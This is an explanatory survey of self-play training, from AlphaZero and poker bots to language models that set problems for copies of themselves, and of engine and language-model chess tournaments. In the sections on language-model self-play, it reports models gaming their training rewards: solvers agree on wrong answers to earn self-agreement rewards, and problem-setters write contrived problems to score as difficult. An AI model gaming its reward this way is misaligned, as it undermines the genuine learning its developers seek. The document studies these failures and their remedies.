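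AlphaGo Zero's rating rose smoothly, with no sign of the cycles that simple self-play produces in rock-paper-scissors. Its training games always came from the best version so far, which a new version could replace only by winning 55% of the games in a test match. This rule may explain the smooth rise, but AlphaZero also improved steadily without it, always using the latest network to generate its training games.

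AlphaZero used one algorithm and nearly the same settings for all three games. Silver and colleagues generated the games on 5,000 first-generation TPUs and trained the networks on 64 newer ones. They tested the finished programs in matches of 100 games:

| Game | Self-play games | Training time | Opponent | Wins, draws, losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish, a 2016 champion engine | 28, 72, 0 |
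| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo, the 2017 champion engine | 90, 2, 8 |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero after three days' training | 60, 0, 40 |

AlphaZero passed Stockfish's rating after four hours of training. This widely reported figure is a little misleading because the training used 5,000 chips, and the same computation would take more than two years on a single chip.

*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a method can be both general and strong. The method is general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network can't play shogi. Chess, shogi and Go also all have exact rules that a computer can simulate millions of times, and an unambiguous result. The experiments show that a program can become superhuman at such games without human examples, but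 not that self-play would work where nobody can simulate the consequences of an action or say who won. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) noted in *AlphaZero* that systems with a highly developed skill often fail when the task changes slightly.

### The dispute over the Stockfish match

The chess match drew criticism as soon as the results appeared. *AlphaZero Chess*, by Doggers, published a long comment from Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors. Each program had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish could not use its code for deciding when to spend more time on a move. The Stockfish version was a year old and ran on 64 threads, more than its developers had properly tested, with only 1 gigabyte of memory for positions it had already analysed. Romstad expected far more draws under normal conditions. He also called the comparison "apples to orangutans", because Stockfish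 ran on ordinary computers and AlphaZero on chips that nobody could buy.

In early 2018, DeepMind ran a longer match between AlphaZero and Stockfish, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as in the engine championship it had won. According to ChessBase's *Inside the (deep) mind of AlphaZero*, Stockfish also had 32 gigabytes of memory and access to endgame tables. AlphaZero won 155 games, drew 839 and lost 6.

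Romstad was right about the draws, which rose from 72% to 84%. AlphaZero's score fell from 64% to 57%, reducing its advantage from about 100 Elo points to about 50. It still won clearly, and also beat a newer version of Stockfish. In another match, Stockfish used a strong opening book (a stored collection of good first moves) and won a substantial number of games with White, according to *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*, but still lost overall. Some of those wins may not have been due to the book, because AlphaZero randomised some of its opening moves in that match to avoid repeating games, and Silver and colleagues report that this led to some losses.

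The hardware objection is harder to resolve because TPUs and ordinary processors can't be compared exactly. The most persuasive reply is a test that AlphaZero won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 60 million, so in that test AlphaZero examined roughly one position for every 10,000 of Stockfish's.

### MuZero and learned rules

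AlphaZero's search needs the rules of the game to work out which position follows each move, which moves are then legal, and whether the game is over. MuZero, which Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced in 2019, replaces these rules inside the search with a learned model.

The model has three parts. The first turns the current position into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. The second takes a hidden state and a move and predicts the next hidden state, along with any immediate reward. The third predicts good moves and the final result from a hidden state. Training runs the model five moves ahead and adjusts all three parts together so that their predictions match the search's move probabilities and the actual outcomes. The hidden state doesn't have to resemble a board, as long as it leads to useful predictions.

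MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. It also beat the previous best learning program in 42 of 57 Atari video games. The Atari games are single-player, so those results are evidence for planning with a learned model, not for self-play.

MuZero does without the rules only in its search, though people often describe it as learning without them. It still gets the legal moves in the current position and the winner from the real game, and it needs millions of games played under the true rules. The accuracy of the learned model also matters. In Go, MuZero kept improving as its search time rose to 10 seconds per move, about 100 times longer than in training. In Atari, the benefit of more search levelled off at around 100 simulations, probably because the model was less accurate there.

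### Training compute and search compute

A programmer can make an AlphaZero-style player stronger by training it longer or by letting it search more during play. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured the trade-off between the two in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Hex suits this purpose because the same rules work on boards of any size. Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved 2,800 versions of them during training. An existing program that plays perfectly on these boards gave the ratings a fixed upper reference point, and the strongest networks matched it.

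In Hex, between beginner level and perfect play, a tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points. Doubling compute therefore added about 150 points, which predicts a score of about 70% against an agent trained with half as much. Each one-cell increase in board width multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Strength rose smoothly with compute, and results on small boards predicted those on larger ones quite accurately. However, the range of board sizes was narrow, and competitive Hex usually uses boards of at least 11×11, where nobody knows what perfect play looks like.

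On the 9×9 board, ten times more training could replace about 15 times more search, so a network that needed 150 simulations per move to reach a certain level would then need only about 10. Jones was surprised by this at first, because search seemed to need much less computation than training. But search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all the positions that might arise. A developer trains the network once, but the program searches at every move, so longer training saves computation overall if the program will play many games.

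Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found the same kind of relationship in Connect Four and Pentago, both for training compute and for network size. The relationship is a power law, so multiplying the compute by a fixed factor multiplies the odds of winning by a fixed factor. For Jones's Hex data, the odds grow roughly as compute to the power 1.3. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that such laws let a developer choose the best network size for a given amount of compute before training starts. It also reports games in which larger networks stopped improving or became worse, even with exact rules and unlimited training games. In those games, positions from the end of the game were unusually common in the training data, and the larger networks appeared to get better at these while getting worse at early positions, which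 matter more.

### What other games required

AlphaZero's loop assumes that two players take turns and see the whole board. Poker and the large video games violate at least one of these assumptions, and their designers had to add something to self-play. Four of the resulting programs beat strong human players, but each did so under restrictions:

| Program | Human opponents | Sample | Result | Restrictions |
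| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Libratus, 2017 | Four specialists in two-player poker | 120,000 hands | Won 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand | Players got the same number of chips at the start of every hand |
| Pluribus, 2019 | Five professionals at a time, from a pool of 13 | 10,000 hands | Won 48 thousandths per hand, with a standard error of 25 | The same reset of chips |
| AlphaStar, 2019 | Players on StarCraft II's public server | 30 games by the final version with each of three factions | Rated above 99.8% of ranked players | Limited actions per second and a limited camera view |
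| OpenAI Five, 2019 | OG, the reigning world champions at Dota 2 | 2 games | Won both | 17 of more than 100 characters, and no items for controlling extra units |

**Poker.** The right way to play a poker hand depends on what the player would have done with other hands, whereas a chess program can analyse the current position without considering how the players got there. If a poker program works out its best play in the last round of betting by assuming that the opponent holds a particular mix of hands, an opponent who knows this could reach that round with a different mix and profit from the wrong assumption.

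Libratus first computed a rough plan for a simplified version of the whole game by self-play, using a form of counterfactual regret minimisation. As a hand progressed, it repeatedly calculated a more detailed strategy for the situation it had reached. According to Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, this new strategy always had to fit the plan for the whole game. Roughly, this meant that it must not give the opponent a reason to steer towards that situation with any particular hand.

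Brown and Sandholm (2017) explain in *Libratus* that the third component extended the plan overnight by computing responses to bet sizes that the professionals had used but the original plan had left out. Lisý and Bowling had found large weaknesses in how earlier poker programs handled unplanned bet sizes. Carnegie Mellon University stressed that the techniques use no human data. This is accurate for the original plan, but the overnight additions depended on what the human opponents did.

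The match lasted 120,000 hands, enough to make it very unlikely that Libratus won by luck. The result shows that Libratus was better than four excellent players over 20 days, but not how much a specially trained opponent could win against it.

Pluribus extended the approach to six players. Searching to the end of a six-player hand would take too long, so Pluribus stopped partway and assumed that each player could then follow the original plan or lean towards folding, calling or raising. This helped it handle opponents who adapt. Computing the original plan took eight days on a single 64-core server, a tiny fraction of the computing AlphaZero used. In the first experiment, Pluribus won by a little less than two standard errors, so the evidence that it was better than its opponents is considerably weaker than for Libratus. In a second experiment, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against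 five copies of Pluribus and lost an average of 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 15 thousandths.

**StarCraft II** is a war game in which players build armies in real time and see only the parts of the map near their own units. DeepMind's AlphaStar first learned to imitate about 971,000 recorded human games, because random actions would almost never amount to a sensible strategy. It then trained in a league designed to prevent cycling. The league's main agents played against one another and against earlier versions. Other agents, called exploiters, trained only to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole, so that the main agents would have to fix them.

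An earlier version of AlphaStar beat two professionals 10–0 in December 2018, but it could view every visible part of the map at once. The following month, a version that had to move a camera as people do lost a live game to one of the same professionals. The final version in the table, which used a camera and had a stricter limit on how fast it could act, reached the grandmaster league with all three factions. It mostly played whoever the server matched it with, so its results don't show that it could beat the world's best players. Agents trained without human data were much weaker, so AlphaStar is poor evidence that self-play can work without human examples.

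**Dota 2.** OpenAI Five controlled a team of five characters in a game that lasts about 45 minutes. It used neither search nor a league. OpenAI trained it for ten months with a general policy gradient method and no human games. About 80% of its training games were against its latest version and the rest against older ones. OpenAI randomised properties such as the characters' health and speed to widen the range of situations. The developers also added intermediate rewards, for example for collecting gold, based on their own judgement of what matters in the game, because a win or loss at the end of such a long game gives little information about any one action.

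The two wins against OG are a very small sample. OpenAI then opened the program to the public for a few days, and it won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games, losing 42 to human teams. The restriction on characters applied in all of these games.

These programs needed more human help when random play was less likely to lead to anything useful or when results took longer to appear. Diplomacy agents needed human data for a different reason. They have to cooperate with people, whose conventions they may never learn through self-play.

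### Engines since AlphaZero

DeepMind never released AlphaZero. Romstad had worried that only large companies would be able to train such engines, but he thought a network of volunteers might manage it. In 2018, volunteers started Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine based on AlphaZero's method, and it became one of the strongest in the world. Its success is independent evidence that the method works, because DeepMind itself had run both of AlphaZero's matches against Stockfish. In Go, David Wu's KataGo, released in 2019, surpassed a leading open-source engine with about a fiftieth of the training compute, partly because Wu added knowledge of Go that AlphaGo Zero had left out, such as inputs that mark certain capturing sequences.

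In 2020, Stockfish began replacing its handwritten evaluation with a small neural network, while keeping its fast traditional search. The network in version 19, released on September 5, 2026, was trained on hundreds of billions of positions (Stockfish, 2026). A strong Leela network rescored all of them, so Stockfish now learns to evaluate positions largely from an engine that learned by self-play. Version 19 gained up to 44 Elo points over version 18, almost as much as AlphaZero's advantage over Stockfish in the 1,000-game match.

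## Training experiments in which language models play themselves

An engine that learns by self-play becomes strong only at its own game. Researchers who apply self-play to language models usually want broader gains, such as in mathematics, logic or coding, without new human examples. They have tried two designs. In one, the model plays an ordinary game, such as poker, against a copy of itself. In the other, one copy writes problems and another tries to solve them. Both are called self-play, but only the first has an opponent and fixed rules. In the second, the training process also has to find sensible problems and correct answers, and most of its failures come from getting these wrong.

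### Playing a game against a copy

SPIRAL, a method from 2025, trains a language model on text versions of Tic-Tac-Toe, Kuhn poker (a simple form of poker with a three-card deck) and a simple trading game. The same model plays both sides, and training reinforces the winner's written reasoning as well as its moves. MARSHAL applies the same idea to several games.

A model trained on only a few games soon stops learning much from them. Perfect play in Tic-Tac-Toe always ends in a draw, and a draw gives little information about which moves were good. In *GAMESMITH* (October 2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues trained four models on SPIRAL's games, and draws rose from about 10% of games to between 25% and 31% over 200 training steps. Their method, GameSmith, uses a language model to write new games.

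OpenAI's GPT-5 describes a game in words, then turns the description into code. It writes only the missing parts of one of three templates, which cover placing pieces on a grid, betting on hidden cards and trading resources. The template's fixed code controls what each player sees and converts the result into a reward, so a bug in the new code can't award a win to both sides. In one of the new betting games, the hand whose sum is closest to a target without exceeding it wins. In one of the grid games, a player who completes a square of one colour loses.

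Code can run without errors and still implement the wrong game. Li and colleagues therefore replay each game from the same random seed with one thing changed. Replacing the opponent's hidden cards must not alter what a player sees before the showdown, and renaming the pieces must not alter the result. Games between simple score-maximising bots must also be able to produce a winner. The team added this test after a trading game passed the others but always ended in a draw, because every available trade left at least one side worse off and so the bots never traded.

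A second model, Qwen3-32B from Alibaba, then writes its own code from the same description without seeing the first version. If the two versions disagree about any result, Li and colleagues reject the game. To check the tests, they planted 30 bugs in SPIRAL's three games. The tests caught all 30, but only the comparison between the two versions caught the bugs that swapped the winner and the loser. GPT-5 proposed 80 games, of which 26 entered the training set. Li and colleagues checked ten of these by hand against their descriptions and found small departures in two. Adding SPIRAL's three games and varying the rules, board size and notation brought the set to 336 variants.

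### Why the baseline depends on the seat

After each batch of games, training moves the policy in the direction given by the average of

(R − b) × (the change that makes the moves played more likely)

where R is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The baseline b is an estimate of the result the player could have expected. Subtracting it doesn't bias the training, as long as it doesn't depend on the player's own moves, but a good estimate removes a lot of noise.

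Most games favour whoever moves first. Suppose that between equal copies of a model, the first player wins 70% of games and loses 30%. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, the expected result is 0.4 for the first player and −0.4 for the second. With a baseline of 0 for both, an average game reinforces whatever the first player did and discourages whatever the second player did, including good moves. These errors cancel only over many games. If each player's expected result is subtracted as a separate baseline, a win counts 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second, and a loss counts −1.4 and −0.6. A shared baseline averaged over both players doesn't help, because in a zero-sum game that average is always 0.

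SPIRAL keeps a running average for each game and seat. That works for three games, but a training run visits most of GameSmith's variants only a few times. GameSmith's estimator, CRAB, therefore combines two sources:

b = (n × batch average + 4 × prediction) / (n + 4)

The batch average covers the n other plays of the same game from the same seat in the current batch. A simple model fitted to all earlier results makes the prediction, using only the game's rules, its size and the seat. With the usual n = 4, the two get equal weight, so a batch average of 0.5 and a prediction of 0.1 give a baseline of 0.3. In a test on a frozen model, the combined estimate had a mean squared error of 0.096, compared with 0.240 for the batch average alone and 0.129 for the prediction alone. CRAB also subtracts a rough value for the current position, so a move made from a winning position gets less credit.

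### How much the model's own play adds

GameSmith trains a small "student" model in two stages. The first is distillation, in which the student learns to reproduce the output of a larger model. The larger model, Qwen3-32B, plays the games against itself, and the student learns from its written reasoning and moves. In the second stage, the student plays against a copy of itself. The main student model, Qwen3-4B-Base, has 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Li and colleagues tested it on 13 benchmarks covering mathematics, knowledge, logic and spatial reasoning.

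The student's average score rose from 45.5% to 62.5% after distillation, and then to 64.9% after its own self-play. This self-play added 2.4 of the 19.4 points gained, about an eighth.

| Student | Untrained | Distilled from non-game problems | Distilled from SPIRAL's games | Distilled from GameSmith's games | After its own self-play on GameSmith's games |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
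| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

The self-play scores come from selected checkpoints, while the distillation scores come from the end of training, which slightly favours self-play. Two self-play runs of the 4B model with almost the same baseline also differed by up to 1.7 points at the same training step. The 4B model's 2.4-point gain is probably real, because the model stayed above its starting score at every checkpoint and a second version of the experiment reached 65.0. GLM's 0.3-point gain could easily be chance. The estimator also mattered, since the 4B model reached only 62.7 when trained on the same new games with SPIRAL's running averages.

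The controls show that most of the distillation gain didn't require games. Training the 4B student on the same teacher's solutions to ordinary reasoning problems, with an equal amount of text, raised its score to 60.8 and produced nine tenths of the improvement from GameSmith's games. With SPIRAL's three games, the student scored 60.6. Mistral-Nemo scored almost 5 points higher with the non-game problems than with the whole GameSmith procedure.

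The new games had a small advantage on the other three models, even though the non-game control used only solutions that matched a known correct answer. Competition mathematics made up 43% of the control, yet the game-trained 4B student did better at mathematics, with 45.7% against 40.6%. Li and colleagues point out that many of the betting and trading games require arithmetic. Using a wider variety of games also helped, raising the average from 59.1 with 4 families of games to 63.5 with 23, for the same number of recorded plays.

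In another control, the 4B student trained on the teacher's moves with the reasoning deleted. Its average fell to 28.8, far below its untrained score, because it learned to answer without reasoning first. Any gains from training on the games therefore came from the reasoning written alongside the moves.

### One copy sets problems for another

Absolute Zero, also from 2025, uses short programming tasks instead of ready-made games. A single model writes the tasks and solves them, and a Python interpreter provides the correct answers. R-Zero starts with two copies of a model, a questioner and a solver, and treats the solver's most common answer to each question as correct.

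Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, set out R-Zero's rewards. If a share p of the solver's answers agree with the most common one, the questioner earns

1 − 2 × |p − ½|

minus a penalty for near-duplicates. A question that splits the solver's answers evenly earns 1, while one with 90% agreement earns 0.2. The intention is to keep the questions hard but solvable, which an equally strong opponent does automatically in chess. The solver earns its reward for matching the most common answer, even when that answer is wrong.

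SPADE, which Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *SPADE*, extends the design from single questions to whole environments. One copy writes a Python program that defines a starting situation, the effect of each action and the score, along with a hint. The other copy attempts the task with and without the hint. The designer's reward depends partly on

average score with the hint − average score without it

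For one logged environment, this difference was 0.65 − 0.30 = 0.35. It is close to zero both for tasks the solver has already mastered and for tasks that are hopeless even with help. In the final system, the difference makes up 40% of the designer's reward. The other 60% favours tasks that the solver wins between 40% and 60% of the time.

These games are not zero-sum, so the minimax theorem's guarantee does not apply. Both copies of the model can earn high rewards while drifting towards tasks from which they learn nothing.

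### Contrived problems

Wang and colleagues continued R-Zero's training on Qwen3-4B-Base for 15 rounds. Accuracy on held-out mathematics problems peaked in round 4, and a lasting decline began in round 9. Common warning signs, such as the variety of the generated text, fluctuated but did not reveal the problem. The researchers got a better signal by training a small language model on each round's questions and answers and measuring how much harder the next round's text was to predict. By round 3 the difference had reached zero, so the new text was no harder to predict than the old. Wang and colleagues use this signal to decide when to stop training and, until then, to give unusual examples more weight.

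*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, April 2026) examines what goes wrong in self-play. The researchers trained DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model specialised in formal mathematics, on 3,323 problems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. For each unsolved target problem, a problem-setter wrote a simpler related one, and a solver attempted both. When rewarded only for difficulty, the problem-setter eventually produced problems whose conclusions were long chains of clauses joined by "or". More than 80% of its problems had such conclusions, compared with fewer than 10% of the targets. The solver could prove many of these problems, but they did little to help it with the targets.

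The remedy was a third copy, called the Guide, which rates how relevant and how clearly stated each new problem is. The problem-setter's reward became

(1 − share of attempts that succeed) × Guide's rating

with nothing for a problem that the solver never solves, or for one among the easiest 30%. A problem solved in two of eight attempts and rated 0.8 earns 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, before rescaling within the batch. The researchers fixed the Guide during training, after a long trial run in which they read its problems and adjusted its instructions by hand. The system therefore relied on more human judgement than the name Self-Guided Self-Play suggests.

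With the Guide, the conclusions stayed about as short and simple as those of the targets. Bailey and colleagues fitted curves to the results and predicted that the system would eventually solve 67.1% of the targets with the Guide and 65.5% without it. The difference is modest, since the predicted limit varied by about 1.1% when they removed random parts of the data. Tying each new problem to an unsolved target mattered more. With neither that link nor the Guide, the system did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets alone, whose predicted limit was about 7% lower than the full method's.

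After 6.3 million generated outputs, the 7-billion-parameter model had solved more of the targets than a 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved with four attempts per target. This is a striking result for training, but the comparison is unequal because the smaller model had used roughly 1,900 outputs per target, including those for invented problems, and its total counted every target it had solved at any point.

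The solver can also stall training. With a different training objective, its answers became almost identical from one attempt to the next, so it solved each problem either every time or never. The problem-setter gets no reward in either case, so it stopped learning.

SPADE addressed contrived tasks differently, by giving the designer a new passage from a large collection of human-written documents each time, along with a memory of earlier environments. Without the documents, the designer wrote the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row. With both the memory and the designer's training removed, the solver's average score on eight benchmarks fell to 40.5, almost 10 points below the untrained model's. Because both were removed together, it is unclear which mattered more.

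### Filtering tasks or designing rewards

A solver rewarded for agreeing with itself can score well by giving the same answer every time. If all 16 of its answers to a question are "0", each one earns the full reward, whether or not 0 is correct.

In *Survive or Collapse*, published in May 2026, Pu, Weng and colleagues tested two defences on Qwen3-4B-Base, which had to predict what short Python programs would print. One was a better reward, which compared the solver's answers with the program's actual output. The other was a filter that admitted a task only if its program ran and gave the same output twice. With the filter, accuracy rose from about 14% to between 67% and 71% under every combination of rewards, including rewards for mere agreement, but without it accuracy always fell below 1%.

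The failures had two causes. Solvers rewarded for agreement learned within about 200 steps to agree almost perfectly on wrong answers. Solvers rewarded for the true output failed because the training pool filled with programs that had no single true output. Python, for example, can print the elements of a set in a different order on each run.

Pu and colleagues then repeated the experiment in a tiny programming language where an accepted program can have only one output. The untrained model scored about 53%:

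| Solver's reward | With the filter | Without the filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matching the true output | 61% | 50% and 58% |
| Agreeing with its own other answers | 60% and 63% | 18% and 38% |

(Cells with two figures show results for different problem-setter rewards.) They conclude that the filter matters more than the reward. That is too strong as a general rule, because without the filter, the reward determined whether training held steady or collapsed in these experiments. The filter, too, brings in outside information about which tasks make sense, because it runs each program. A more cautious reading is that training needs this information at some point, and that checking tasks before training on them was the most dependable way to supply it.

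Small leaks in the filter were hard to notice. In runs where both copies were rewarded without reference to the true output, accuracy was 67% when the filter admitted 5% of the bad programs, although the solver's agreement with itself had already begun to diverge from its accuracy. Accuracy was still 65% when the filter admitted 20%, but 0.4% when it admitted 40%. Even with the 40% leak, an average over several kinds of test was slightly above its starting value, so a developer who watched only that average would have missed the collapse. In another run, Pu and colleagues introduced a 5% leak after 150 clean steps, and accuracy ended at 48%, well below the 67% of the run that had leaked from the start. This surprising result suggests that chance plays a considerable part in individual runs.

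Oddly, without the filter, a solver that sought agreement collapsed sooner when the problem-setter was rewarded according to the true outputs. Pu and colleagues suggest that this is because agreement is quickest to reach on clean, well-formed tasks. But elsewhere they argue that agreement is easiest on ambiguous tasks, which doesn't fit well with this explanation.

### What an automatic checker supplies

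When AlphaZero trains on chess, the rules determine who wins and keep the task the same as its opponent improves. A language model that sets its own problems starts without a fixed task or a built-in way to judge success.

A separate program can check whether the solver's answers are correct. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, so the solver can't earn a reward for a false result. A Python interpreter can check answers about code, but only if the program always gives the same output, which is why Pu and colleagues needed their filter. R-Zero has no such checker. It treats the solver's most common answer as correct, so the answers it rewards can change as the solver does.

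But a checker can't be used to judge whether a problem is worth solving. In chess, every training position comes from a game the program is trying to win, so most of what it learns is relevant to winning. A valid Lean theorem, however, can be convoluted and pointless. Bailey and colleagues had to use target problems and the Guide to keep problems relevant, and Liu and colleagues used human-written documents.

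Extending this design beyond mathematics and code would mean generating the checker as well. Bailey and colleagues give the example of controlling a robot, where the problem-setter would need to provide a goal, a simulator and a way to score the result. They suggest the checking may not have to be perfect, since people learn from problems they set themselves. Pu and colleagues cite some supporting evidence from an experiment with fixed tasks, in which a checker that was wrong up to 15% of the time still gave most of the benefit. Their own results are a reason for caution when the model also writes the tasks, because bad tasks in one round influence what the problem-setter writes in the next.

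### Does skill at games transfer to other reasoning?

In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) ran the cleanest test of transfer. They used self-play to train small search programs, similar to MuZero, on four board games, including Connect Four and a simplified Othello. They then trained language models on records of these programs' searches and, as a control, trained other copies on the moves of a simple rule-based bot. The language models never played themselves during training, so the experiment tests the value of game data, not of self-play by a language model.

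| Student | Mathematics, untrained | Mathematics, after the rule bot | Mathematics, after the search programs | New games won, before and after the search programs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 24.1 | 33.9 | 36.6 | 15% → 45% |
| Qwen3-8B, long reasoning off | 48.3 | 51.0 | 51.4 | 45% → 55% |
| Qwen3-8B, long reasoning on | 74.9 | 74.9 | 75.0 | 54% → 63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 | 19.3 | 19.2 | 45% → 50% |

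The rule bot's moves produced almost four fifths of the smallest model's 12.5-point gain in mathematics, so expert play added little. This makes the gain weaker evidence than it may appear that game skill carries over to mathematics. The results in the two bottom rows are even harder to reconcile with general transfer, because those models improved at unfamiliar games but not at mathematics. Qwen3-4B-Base, which had no training in following instructions, probably improved mainly because it learned to reason step by step and present its answer properly, which any reasonably structured data might teach. This doesn't explain why Llama, which was even weaker at mathematics, didn't improve.

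SPADE provides evidence from a larger model. Liu and colleagues used it to train Qwen3 models of 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters, and compared each with the same model trained by reinforcement learning for the same number of iterations on 400 existing hand-built environments. SPADE's average was higher by 1.6, 1.7 and 5.3 points respectively. This comparison is a better control than GameSmith has for its self-play stage, although SPADE also used computation to write tasks and to make attempts with hints.

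Training with SPADE raised a 30-billion-parameter model's average score by 8.1 points. More than four fifths of that gain came from four sets of automatically generated puzzles that resemble the training tasks. Scores rose by 5.4 points on science questions and 4.1 on coding, but by only 1.3 and 0.9 on the two competition-mathematics tests. The results support training on varied tasks that adapt to the learner. SPADE's tasks have no opponent, so the results don't show that competing against a copy of itself teaches a model general reasoning.

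GameSmith does include such competition, but it improved play only slightly. On game variants that the 4B student had not seen in training, its win rate in short series against Qwen3-4B-Instruct rose from 39.7% before its own self-play to 42.5% afterwards. Li and colleagues did not compare this stage with reinforcement learning on ordinary mathematics or logic problems, using the same distilled model and the same amount of computation. Without that comparison, the results cannot show that the games are the reason for any improvement in reasoning. No model trained in these experiments had more than 30 billion parameters, and the results for Qwen3-8B with long reasoning suggest that a model that already reasons well may gain much less.

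## Tournament records: AI against AI

Chess programs have played one another in tournaments since the 1970s. Their main event today is the Top Chess Engine Championship, or TCEC, which holds about two seasons a year on hardware that the organisers supply. The engines play through a series of leagues, and the top two in the highest league meet in a 100-game final. According to Chessdom, an engine needs an estimated rating of at least 3000 to enter.

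### Unbalanced openings in engine chess

From the normal starting position, two leading engines would draw almost every game, as already happens in correspondence chess, where players can consult engines for days over a move. TCEC's organisers therefore choose opening moves that give one side a clear advantage but not a certain win. The engines play each opening twice, once from each side, and a final consists of 50 such pairs of games. If an opening is so lopsided that White wins both games, the pair ends 1–1. An engine gets ahead by winning from the better side and drawing from the worse one.

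Chessdom lists every final that Stockfish has won. These six show the trend:

| Final | Opponent | Stockfish's wins, draws, losses | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January–April 2018 | Houdini | 20, 78, 2 | 59–41 |
| November 2018–February 2019 | Leela | 10, 81, 9 | 50.5–49.5 |
| May–August 2021 | Leela | 19, 74, 7 | 56–44 |
| August–October 2023 | Leela | 27, 50, 23 | 52–48 |
| June–September 2025 | Leela | 36, 43, 21 | 57.5–42.5 |
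| January–April 2026 | Reckless | 41, 36, 23 | 59–41 |

Draws fell from 81 to 36 in seven years. The engines became stronger, which should have produced more draws from level positions, so the organisers most likely chose less balanced openings. The draw rate is therefore a poor measure of how well the engines play. Stockfish won by the same score in 2018 and 2026, equivalent to a lead of about 63 Elo points, but it lost two games in the first match and 23 in the second.

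More decisive games would normally make a score less reliable. If all 100 games in the 2026 final had been independent, the standard error of Stockfish's score would have been 3.9 points, compared with 2.2 in 2018. Playing each opening from both sides removes much of this noise. If Stockfish lost only in openings that it won from the other side, and each of its remaining wins was paired with a draw, the 23 losses would cancel against 23 wins and the standard error would be about 1.7 points.

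Stockfish won the 2026 final of TCEC's Season 29, its twelfth season title in a row. Its opponent, Reckless by Arseniy Surkov, was a surprise because Leela had reached most of the recent finals. Stockfish's recent wins over Leela aren't evidence against self-play, because Stockfish now learns largely from Leela's evaluations. A score of 59–41 also doesn't measure how close either engine is to perfect play, because both may overlook the same winning move.

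### Language models at chess

Language models play in separate events because they would have no chance in TCEC. Google said it launched Game Arena in August 2025 because models may have seen the answers to ordinary benchmark questions during training, and because a benchmark stops distinguishing between models once they all score close to 100%. A game becomes harder as the opponents improve.

The opening exhibition was a knockout among eight models. OpenAI's o3 beat Moonshot's Kimi K2, OpenAI's smaller o4-mini and, in the final, xAI's Grok 4, all by 4–0, as Chessdom reported. The official ranking came from a separate league in which every model played every other. Google had planned more than a hundred games per pair, and the organisers later reported more than 40. The estimated human ratings from August 2025 were 1686 for o3 and 1395 for Grok 4. With that gap, o3 would be expected to score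 84% per game, so if draws are ignored, it would win a four-game match 4–0 about half the time. It would also win 4–0 against an equally strong opponent once in 16 matches on average. The league is therefore much better evidence than the 4–0 final that o3 was stronger.

*ChessArena* (Liu, He et al., 2026) tested 13 language models in more than 800 games. None beat Maia-1100, a neural network that imitates amateur players, and some lost to an opponent that chose its moves at random. A random player rarely gives checkmate, so many of those losses were probably due to illegal moves. The paper appeared in July 2026, but the models it tested date from 2025, so its results are weak evidence about current ones.

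The order of the models is also uncertain. Wizwand's *Chess Playing on Maia 1100* lists September 2025 ratings in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro has 1450 points from only four games, with a plausible range of about 970 to 1930, so its 13-point lead over o3, which had played eight games, is meaningless. Maia-1100 has 1979 points from 44 games, which supports the finding that it was better than the models. The 1100 in its name refers to the online ratings of the people it learned to imitate, which are on a different scale.

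By October 2026, language models were playing much better chess. In the tests of Queen, the chess-trained language model, the best general-purpose model was rated around 2200, although on a different scale from o3's 1686.

Queen's own rating of 2697 comes more from the chess engine Leela than from Queen's language model. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) explains that Queen contains a network taken from Leela. This network reads the board, and a small language model turns its output into a move and a written explanation. The network alone is rated 2987, almost 300 points higher than Queen. Without the network, the language model was rated 514 and lost all 32 of its games. It had learned to rely on the network, so 514 may understate what a model of its size could learn to do alone.

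### How many games separate two players

Under the Elo formula, a player 50 points stronger than its opponent has an expected score of 57.15%, or 0.0715 points per game more than an even result. If there are no draws, the standard deviation of a single game's score is 0.495, so chance moves the average score over n games by about 0.495/√n.

A common standard is to ask for an 80% chance of getting a result so clear that two equal players would produce one like it less than 5% of the time. For this, the expected edge has to be about 2.8 times the effect of chance:

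n = (2.8 × standard deviation / edge)² = (2.8 × 0.495 / 0.0715)² ≈ 375 games

Draws reduce the noise. If 60% of the games are draws and the expected score stays the same, the standard deviation falls to 0.308 and about 145 games are enough. Halving the gap between players requires about four times as many games, so separating players 25 points apart takes around 1,500 games without draws.

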